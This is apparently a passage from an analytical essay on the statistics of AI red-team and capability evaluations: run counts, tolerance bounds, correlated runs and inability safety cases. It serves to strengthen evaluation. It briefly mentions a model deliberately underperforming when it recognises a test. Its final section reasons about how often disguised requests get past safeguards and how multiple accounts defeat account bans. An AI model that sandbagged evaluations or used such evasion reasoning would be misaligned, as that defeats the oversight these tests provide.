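The product in the sequential test is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a result favors one hypothesis over another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this ratio to calculate how much evidence a test provides when it finds no harmful results. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Kaur works for APIsec, a security vendor that may benefit if developers decide they need more adversarial testing, but the calculations are standard and easy to check.

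If p_d is the dangerous rate and p_a the acceptable one, n failures favor the acceptable rate by a factor of

[(1 − p_a) / (1 − p_d)]^n

Three failures are 1.8 times as likely if the agent's success rate is 2% as they are if it is 20%, and ten failures are 7.6 times as likely. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should still see a 35% chance that the agent is dangerous, with the 20% rate, after three failures and a 12% chance after ten.

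Evaluators need far more runs when the rates are low and close together. Kaur usually compares a harmful rate with half that rate:

| Rates compared | Failures for a factor of 2 | For a factor of 10 | For a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If deploying a dangerous system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and both hypotheses seemed equally likely beforehand, the evidence has to favor the safe hypothesis by a factor of 100. If a dangerous system would succeed in 20% of runs and a safe one in 2%, that takes only 23 failures in a row.

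Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks work well for common harms but are several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur's examples allow up to 100,000 prompts, which is realistic when a trial is one question to a chatbot. At $54 per agent run, 300 runs would be a generous budget. If all 300 failed, they could shift the odds tenfold toward an acceptable success rate over a dangerous one only if the dangerous rate is above about 1.5% and the acceptable rate is half of it. Failures are stronger evidence when the alternative is that the agent can't succeed at all, in which case 300 failures favor that alternative over a 1% success rate by a factor of 20.

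A single success can even support a developer's claim that the agent rarely succeeds. One success in 100 runs is about 12 times as likely at a success rate of 1% as at 5%, because a 5% rate would produce about five successes on average. But one success also disproves any claim that the agent can't do the task, however many later runs fail.

The formula also shows why evaluators should know how often their test detects a capable system. If a procedure would succeed 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 10% of the time with an acceptable one, a single failure has a factor of 9. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the factor is only 1.5, even though the procedure detects the dangerous model just as often. Kaur recommends measuring the first rate on a positive control, a model already known to have the capability, and says that almost no laboratory reports that rate.

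Evaluators also have to count each run as one trial, however many attempts it contains. If a red-teamer sends 100 prompts and adapts each to the previous answers, Kaur counts them as one trial. Similarly, an agent that trains ten candidate models in one run and fails with all of them has failed once, because its later choices depend on the earlier ones.

### When scores fall far short of the threshold

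All these methods reduce a run to success or failure. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 50. An agent whose three runs score 12, 14 and 16 would have the same record of three failures as an agent whose runs score 47, 48 and 49, though the first is further from danger.

A one-sided tolerance bound uses the distance. It is a score that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of all future runs will stay below:

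mean + K × SD

If scores followed a bell curve and the evaluators knew its true mean and standard deviation, K would be 1.645, because 95% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. With few runs, K has to be much larger to allow for errors in estimating both the mean and the standard deviation.

| Runs | K | Bound on the success probability from counting failures alone |
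|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.66 | 63% |
| 5 | 4.20 | 45% |
| 10 | 2.91 | 26% |
| 20 | 2.40 | 14% |
| 30 | 2.22 | 9.5% |

For scores of 12, 14 and 16, the bound is 14 + 7.66 × 2, or about 29, well below 50. For 47, 48 and 49 it is about 56, so those runs don't show that the success probability is below 5%.

For Claude Opus 4.6 on PostTrainBench (23.2 ± 1.8 over three full runs), the tolerance bound is 23.2 + 7.66 × 1.8, or about 37, well below the official models' score of 51.1. This puts the chance of a run reaching 51.1 below 5%, whereas counting failures would show only that it is at most 63%. Using the combined standard deviation of 2.5 points from all ten repeated entries would lower the bound to about 30, because an estimate based on many more runs needs a smaller multiplier.

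This is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 would not match the official models' overall score under the benchmark's conditions, but each of the three scores averages 28 trained models, so it isn't evidence about any single one. Rank and colleagues found agents that beat an official model on function calling even though every agent scored far lower overall. A bound for a single dangerous model would have to come from repeated runs of the configuration that might produce it.

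### When the bell curve fails

The assumption that scores follow a bell curve is also least safe for single configurations. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 30.8 ± 50.8 on function calling, which would give a tolerance bound of 420 on a scale that ends at 100. A bound that high is useless, but nobody would mistake it for evidence of safety.

It would be worse if the evaluators had seen only failures. About a third of this agent's function-calling runs did very well. If that is its true success rate, there is a 30% chance that three runs all score low. If they score 1, 1.5 and 2, the mean is 1.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the tolerance bound is 5.3. The evaluators would conclude that at least 95% of runs score below 5.3, when one in three scores close to 90. The upper bound on the success rate after three failures, 63%, would have been correct, because the true rate is about a third.

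Three similar scores can't show whether there is a second group of much higher ones. If the judge resets all three runs, the tolerance bound equals the base model's score, even if one of the three models was excellent.

The highest observed score can serve as a tolerance bound for any distribution. If n runs are independent, the chance that all of them fall in the lowest 95% of the distribution is 0.95^n. This drops below 5% at 59 runs, the same number of failures that evaluators need to show that a success probability is below 5%. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve lets evaluators use three or ten runs instead of 59, but they need some reason to believe that assumption. One reason would be a smooth spread of scores in many earlier runs of a similar configuration, with total failures and sudden successes both rare.

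### Why 84 runs are not 84 trials

Three runs of each PostTrainBench configuration add up to 84 agent runs. If none of the 84 produced a dangerous model, the formula for n failures would give an upper bound of 3.5%, which looks much better than the 63% for three failures.

The 3.5% is a valid bound on the average success probability across the 28 configurations, even if they differ. But someone misusing the model won't choose a configuration at random. Suppose success is impossible in 27 of them and has a probability of 60% in the last. The average is then only 2.1%, and there is a 6.4% chance that all 84 runs fail, which is the chance that the last configuration's three runs all fail. For the most dangerous configuration, the bound is still 63%, because only three of the 84 runs tested it.

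In the published results, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8 on function calling but 0.6 on competition mathematics, so its probability of success clearly varies between configurations. To show that the probability is below 5% in every configuration, evaluators would need 59 failures in each, or 1,652 runs in total. With Claude Opus 4.6, this would cost up to about $94,000.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves a more general result about estimating how well a model performs in several environments. If nothing links the environments, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of environments, and estimating only the worst case is no easier than estimating all of them. If the same test items are informative about many environments, far fewer tests can be enough, and at best the number grows only with the logarithm of the number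 of environments. Evaluators who want to pool runs therefore need evidence that success in one configuration predicts success in another. It might for two base models from the same family, but it probably doesn't for function calling and competition mathematics.

Repeated runs of one configuration can also provide less information than the same number of independent runs. If evaluators make ten runs on the same day, a faulty data server or an unusual version of the agent's model may affect all ten. If 30 runs take place in three batches of ten, and the correlation between outcomes within a batch is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 30 runs then provide about as much information as 11 independent runs.

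| Assumption about the 30 failures | Upper bound on the success probability |
|---|---|
| All runs are independent | 9.5% |
| Each batch has its own success probability (beta-binomial model) | 17.5% |
| The runs count as 30 / 2.8 independent ones | 24% |
| All runs in a batch share the same outcome | 63% |

Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the binomial formula gives only a rough approximation, and prefers the beta-binomial model. In that model, each batch has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and the bound applies to the average of those probabilities.

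Correlation causes even larger errors in calculations that multiply probabilities. In an example by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a hidden condition determines whether all of an agent's attempts succeed or all fail. If the condition is favorable 10% of the time, the agent completes a task with two milestones 10% of the time, but multiplying the milestones' success probabilities would give 1%.

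Evaluators can't estimate the within-batch correlation ρ from the failures, because 30 identical outcomes show no variation within or between batches. They have to take ρ from similar configurations where some runs succeeded, or calculate the bound for several plausible values. Spreading the runs over many days and machines also helps, since 30 batches of one run each would leave no within-batch correlation to correct for.

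## When can an inability argument withstand run-to-run variance?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and AI developers have begun to adapt them. An inability argument is the simplest kind. For an agent that trains models, the argument is that a certain harm requires a certain kind of trained model and the agent failed to produce one in tests, so the agent cannot cause the harm. Run-to-run variance affects every step of this argument, including those before and after the test.

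### From a harm to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The template starts from risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person without security skills uses the system to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Developers should test at least the easiest attacks, because a system that can't enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones.

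Evaluators then replace the real attack with proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the system has to find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable program. A score counts as worrying if a system that reaches it could lift the unskilled person to the level of a security apprentice. Developers also have to show that they drew out the system's full ability.

The template doesn't cover agents that train other models, but it needs only one change to do so: the trained model, rather than the agent, attempts the exercises.

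| Step | For an agent that trains models | Where variance enters |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | An attacker uses the agent to train a model that finds vulnerabilities | The attacker can repeat the training and keep the best model |
| Proxy task | The trained model attempts capture-the-flag exercises | Training for the exercises may be more or less reliable than training for real attacks |
| Threshold | The score of a security apprentice | People's scores vary too, so the threshold is an estimate |
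| Result | Every trained model scores below the threshold | The agent's choices, the training and the scoring all add randomness |
| Elicitation | The evaluators' tools, prompts and budget match the attacker's | A few noisy runs can't show which set-up works best |
| Conclusion | The attacker can't get such a model | The risk grows with the number of attempts |

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false and suggest that later work should assign probabilities. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) includes a step in which evaluators use the runs of each task to estimate the probability that the model can solve it, but says that evaluators usually don't do this explicitly. When they don't, they can easily record three failures as "cannot", although an agent that succeeds in more than half of its runs could fail three times in a row.

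Variance also makes it hard to know when elicitation is finished. Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain. Suppose a single configuration's scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the rough figure derived earlier from PostTrainBench. Evaluators would then need about 92 runs with each of two prompts to detect a five-point improvement 80% of the time. With three runs of each, they could reliably detect only an improvement of about 27 points. Many useful changes would appear to have no effect, and the evaluators might conclude that they had already elicited the best the agent could do.

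### A weak claim and a defensible one

"The agent could not train such a model" sounds strong but is hard to defend, because it covers every scaffold, every budget and any number of attempts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe the choice that developers face. They can make a sweeping claim and have little confidence in it, or make a narrower claim with a stated probability and have more. A narrower claim might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

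Between 1 and 14 September, version 2.1 of the agent made 60 independent attempts to train Gemma-3-4B to find software vulnerabilities, each with ten hours on one H100. No trained model scored 40 or more on 1,000 new questions, including models from runs that broke the rules. With 95% confidence, the chance of reaching 40 is at most 4.9% in one such attempt and at most 14% across three. The claim assumes that an attacker makes no more than three attempts and has no better scaffold or larger budget.

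Readers can dispute the assumed limit of three attempts, which is hard to believe if an attempt costs about $54, as on PostTrainBench. With 20 attempts, the same 60 failures would give an upper bound of 63% on the chance of at least one success.

An inability claim needs dates because it can become false. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) requires a separate argument that the system will stay incapable while people use and modify it. The best score on PostTrainBench has already risen since March 2026, and a better scaffold can raise the score of a model that hasn't changed. If the claim fails, a developer can withdraw a model it serves from its own computers but not one whose weights it has published, so the original claim about a published model has to leave room for later improvements.

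### Confidence in the whole argument

Barrett and colleagues studied how doubts add up in a small part of the template from Goemans and colleagues, where seven components must all hold. If the components are independent and equally probable, each needs a probability of about 99.3% (the seventh root of 0.95) to give 95% confidence in the whole. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts (each component's probability of being false), gives almost the same answer. With the example probabilities that Barrett and colleagues first assigned, confidence in the whole was 20% by multiplication and zero by adding doubts.

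Their seven components concern the response to incidents, such as whether monitoring would detect a new kind of attack within a day. But the arithmetic is the same for any seven claims that must all be true. Suppose one of them is that the agent's success probability is below 5%. To support it at 99.3% confidence instead of 95%, evaluators need 97 failures in a row instead of 59, which would cost about $2,000 more at $54 per run. (This is a rough comparison, because a confidence level isn't the probability that a claim is true.)

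The extra runs don't strengthen the other six components. If evaluators are 95% sure of the statistical claim but only 80% sure that their elicitation was good enough, they can be about 76% sure of both. Another 31 failures would raise their confidence in the statistical claim to 99%, but their confidence in both to just 79%. Money spent on better elicitation would probably help more.

This calculation is more useful for finding the weakest claim in a safety case than for measuring how safe a system is. Every claim a developer adds lowers the overall percentage, so a thorough safety case can score lower than a careless one. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this and also warn that real claims are rarely independent.

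### What more runs cannot repair

Repeated runs average out whatever differs between them, but they can't correct a problem that they all share. If the scaffold loses the agent's files, the time limit is too short or the scoring program rejects correct answers, every run will fail for the same reason. A model that deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test may also do so in every run.

Let b be the gap between the average score in the test and the average that an attacker with a better set-up would get. If evaluators use their measured average to estimate the attacker's, the expected squared error is

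SD² / n + b²

More runs reduce only the error that comes from run-to-run variance. With a standard deviation of 6 points between runs and a fixed gap of 8 points, the typical error is 8.5 points after four runs and 8.0 after 100.

A narrower interval can be more misleading about what the agent can do. In the invented example from the beginning, four runs averaged 25 with a 95% interval of about 15.5 to 34.5, and 100 runs with the same mean and spread had an interval of 23.8 to 26.2. Suppose a better scaffold would raise the average to 33. If evaluators repeated the experiment many times, the intervals from four runs would contain 33 a little more than half the time, and those from 100 runs almost never would. The narrower interval is a better estimate of the average with the weak scaffold, but anyone who reads it as the agent's limit will wrongly rule out an average the agent could reach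 with the better one.

On PostTrainBench, Yu and colleagues measured 19.7 for GPT-5.4 with the OpenCode scaffold and 26.9 with Codex and ready-made procedures. Suppose evaluators had tested only the first set-up, with 20 full runs that averaged 19.7 and had the combined standard deviation of 2.5. Their interval would be 18.5 to 20.9, far below what the same model could reach. Luck may explain part of the 7.2-point gap, which would be only about two standard errors if each score came from a single full run.

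*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) studies a similar problem with a simulation that treats test results as a lower bound on what a system can do. In one scenario, the tests' detection rate drops to 10% for dangers above a certain level. Once the system's true capability passes that level, the bound falls further and further below it, so evaluators using such tests would underestimate the most capable systems the most.

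Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the system on examples of people doing the proxy task, because failure after such training is stronger evidence of inability. This would take a lot of work for an agent that trains models, since a single example could take a person a whole day to produce. The results of fine-tuning also vary randomly. If evaluators fine-tune the agent once and then run it 60 times, all 60 runs depend on that one fine-tuning run, which may have gone unusually badly. It would be safer to fine-tune several copies and divide the runs among them.

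Evaluators can find a problem that affects every run only by changing something the runs have in common, for instance by using a larger budget, another team's scaffold or a model already known to have the capability. The money for these tests could otherwise pay for more repeat runs. Sixty failures with one scaffold give an upper bound of 4.9% on that scaffold's success rate but almost no evidence about other scaffolds. Ten failures with each of six scaffolds cover more of what an attacker might try, but the upper bound for each scaffold rises to 26%.

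### What Anthropic discloses about repeated runs

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic concludes that the model can't replace its research staff, mainly because employees used it extensively and found that it wasn't close to doing so. The conclusion doesn't rest on a set of failed runs. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 still listed a suite of research tasks that included language-model training and reinforcement learning, but Anthropic didn't run its automated research tasks for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them.

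Dropping tests that a system passes is reasonable, because they can't show inability. But it also removes results for which Anthropic could have stated a number of runs and a bound. In August 2026, Anthropic reported less confidence than before in its low estimate of this risk, partly because its most concrete tests no longer distinguished between the models.

One remaining test, CoBench, has the model find the causes of engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and it counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as further evidence that the model can't replace them. The card's description of the test doesn't include the number of runs.

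The card gives a 95% interval for Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Mythos 5.1 scores 162.0, with an interval of 158.2 to 169.0. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, so the interval reflects how much the score depends on the choice of benchmarks, not how much it would vary if the model were run on them again. Even as a measure of benchmark choice, the interval may be too narrow. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks produces only about half the spread of drawing a whole new set, and the card doesn't mention a correction for this.

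Repeated runs are much easier to find in the biology section, where agents build predictive models. In one task, the agent has two hours and a GPU to learn from measured RNA sequences, predict the results for new ones and design better sequences. Each AI model made eight attempts, and 57 people had done the same task. Anthropic set two levels of notable capability, one for a mean score above the 75th percentile of the human scores and one for a mean score above the best human score.

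On prediction, Mythos 5.1's mean score passed the first level and the 90th percentile. One of its eight attempts beat the best person, so the model would have passed the second level too if Anthropic had used its best attempt instead of the mean. The comparison is lopsided because it sets an average AI attempt against the best of 57 people. If the AI attempts and the people's scores had the same normal distribution, the AI mean would be about 2.3 standard deviations below the expected best human score, even though 57 AI attempts would be as likely as the 57 people to include the top score overall.

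One success in eight attempts also leaves the success probability uncertain, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.3% to 53%. If the true probability is one in eight, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 93% chance of beating the best person at least once.

Anthropic treats these levels as early indicators. It judged that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, largely because specialists who worked with the model found its ideas and strategy weak. The card also helpfully plots individual attempts, but it leaves out those below the human median, so readers may not be able to recalculate the average or the spread.

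In another task, agents predict which altered viruses for gene therapy will assemble correctly. Anthropic ran eight attempts under each of five conditions. In three of the conditions, the agent received data and had to train its own protein model. The threshold for notable capability applies only to a condition without training data, so there is no threshold for the results most relevant to an agent that trains models.

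METR also tested the model, partly with a version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly. In its statement in the card, METR describes the result as markedly better than those of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but gives no scores or number of runs.

Anthropic has also argued inability by comparing a new model with older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance the frontier. An argument like this depends on the safety case for the older model and needs enough runs to rule out an important improvement. On PostTrainBench, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, if the two models were equally good, evaluators would need about 20 full runs of each for an 80% chance of showing that the new one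 is less than two points better. Finding no significant difference after three runs of each wouldn't show this.

### When a few runs are enough

An inability argument doesn't need many repeat runs if the system is far below the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call this distance a margin of safety and consider inability arguments strong when it is large. They note that GPT-2, a model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Confirming this would not require 59 runs. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* likewise advises less confidence as test results approach the threshold.

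The required margin depends on the run-to-run standard deviation. The table shows how many points below the threshold the average must lie, using the earlier tolerance bound, which assumes a bell curve.

| Runs | Average over 28 configurations (SD 2.5) | One configuration (SD 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 3, with the SD estimated from them | 19 | 92 |
| 10, with the SD estimated from them | 7 | 35 |
| 3, with the SD known from earlier work | 6 | 31 |

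Three runs can be enough for a benchmark average. For a single configuration on a 100-point scale, they are enough only if evaluators already know how much its scores vary between runs. Even then, a large gap can mislead if the scores fall into separate groups, as they did for GPT-5.1 Codex Max on function calling.

Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of the task, which is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Evaluators could give the agent a finished dataset, more time or a lower target score. If the agent still fails repeatedly, the original task is probably well beyond its ability.

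Easier tasks also help when dangerous successes are too rare to appear in the number of runs evaluators can afford. As Kaur points out, the rate depends on what the scorer counts. If an agent produces a dangerous model in 0.1% of runs and a half-capable one in 10%, 300 runs will probably contain no dangerous model but about 30 half-capable ones. Evaluators who record only complete successes would miss the warning that the agent sometimes gets partway.

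### Cost, false alarms and safeguards

Cost is a weak reason to skip repeat runs when the trained model is small and 60 runs cost a few thousand dollars, but it is a serious one when a single attempt needs, say, $1 million of computing. An attacker might be able to afford only one such attempt, but evaluators would need 29 attempts, all of them failures, to show with 95% confidence that an attempt's chance of success is at most 10%. Those attempts would cost $29 million, so an inability argument for such an attack has to rely on smaller experiments or other evidence.

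More runs also produce more false alarms. Suppose every model the agent trains would answer 25% of questions correctly in the long run, and evaluators raise an alarm when a model scores at least 40% on a 30-question test. Each model has a 5% chance of reaching 40% by luck, so 20 runs would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Evaluators can easily check an alarm by testing the same model on 1,000 new questions, where luck would almost never produce a score of 40%, but they can't check a false reassurance this way because the dangerous model that a later run would have produced doesn't exist yet. If a model scores high because its training went unusually well, the alarm is real, even if most runs would have produced harmless models.

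A developer may prefer to assume that the agent has the capability and rely on safeguards, which makes the exact probability of success less important. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos 5.1 when it extended its biological safeguards without concluding that the model had reached the higher danger level. The AI Security Institute points out that safeguards against misuse still depend on some claims of inability, such as that the system couldn't cause serious harm on its own initiative. The safeguards also have to stop the agent before it delivers the trained model, since an attacker who has downloaded the weights can run them without monitoring.

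A developer can limit the number of attempts with safeguards, but not with an inability argument. Suppose a disguised request gets past the safeguards 5% of the time, and the agent then succeeds in 20% of runs. Each request has a 1% chance of success, so an attacker who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the attacker's account after the first blocked request, the total chance stays at about 1%, however many requests the attacker had planned. But an attacker who can open 100 accounts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.
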